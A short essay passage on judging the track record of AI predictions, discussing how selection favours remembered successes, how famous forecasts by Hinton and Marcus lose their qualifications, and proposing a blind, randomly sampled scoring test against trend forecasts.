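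Selection can also overrepresent successful predictions. Sutskever and Amodei became leaders of the industry partly because scaling worked, so people now look up what they said in 2014. Researchers who were just as confident about a method that failed are mostly forgotten, as are engineers who correctly predicted that a minor change to a network wouldn't help.

Famous predictions also lose their qualifications. The entry on Geoffrey Hinton in Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed AI predictions, gives 2021 as the deadline for his forecast and leaves out his remark that it might take ten years. People who remember only the title of Marcus's essay won't know that he wrote "may" and "perhaps".

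A fairer test would draw predictions at random from one year's papers and talks. Judges who didn't know who had made each prediction could decide which were clear enough to score and what had happened by a fixed date. They would also need to score a trend forecast for each question, because a mechanistic forecast can be right without improving on the trend forecast. Nobody has yet drawn such a sample, so the success rate of mechanistic predictions about AI is unknown.
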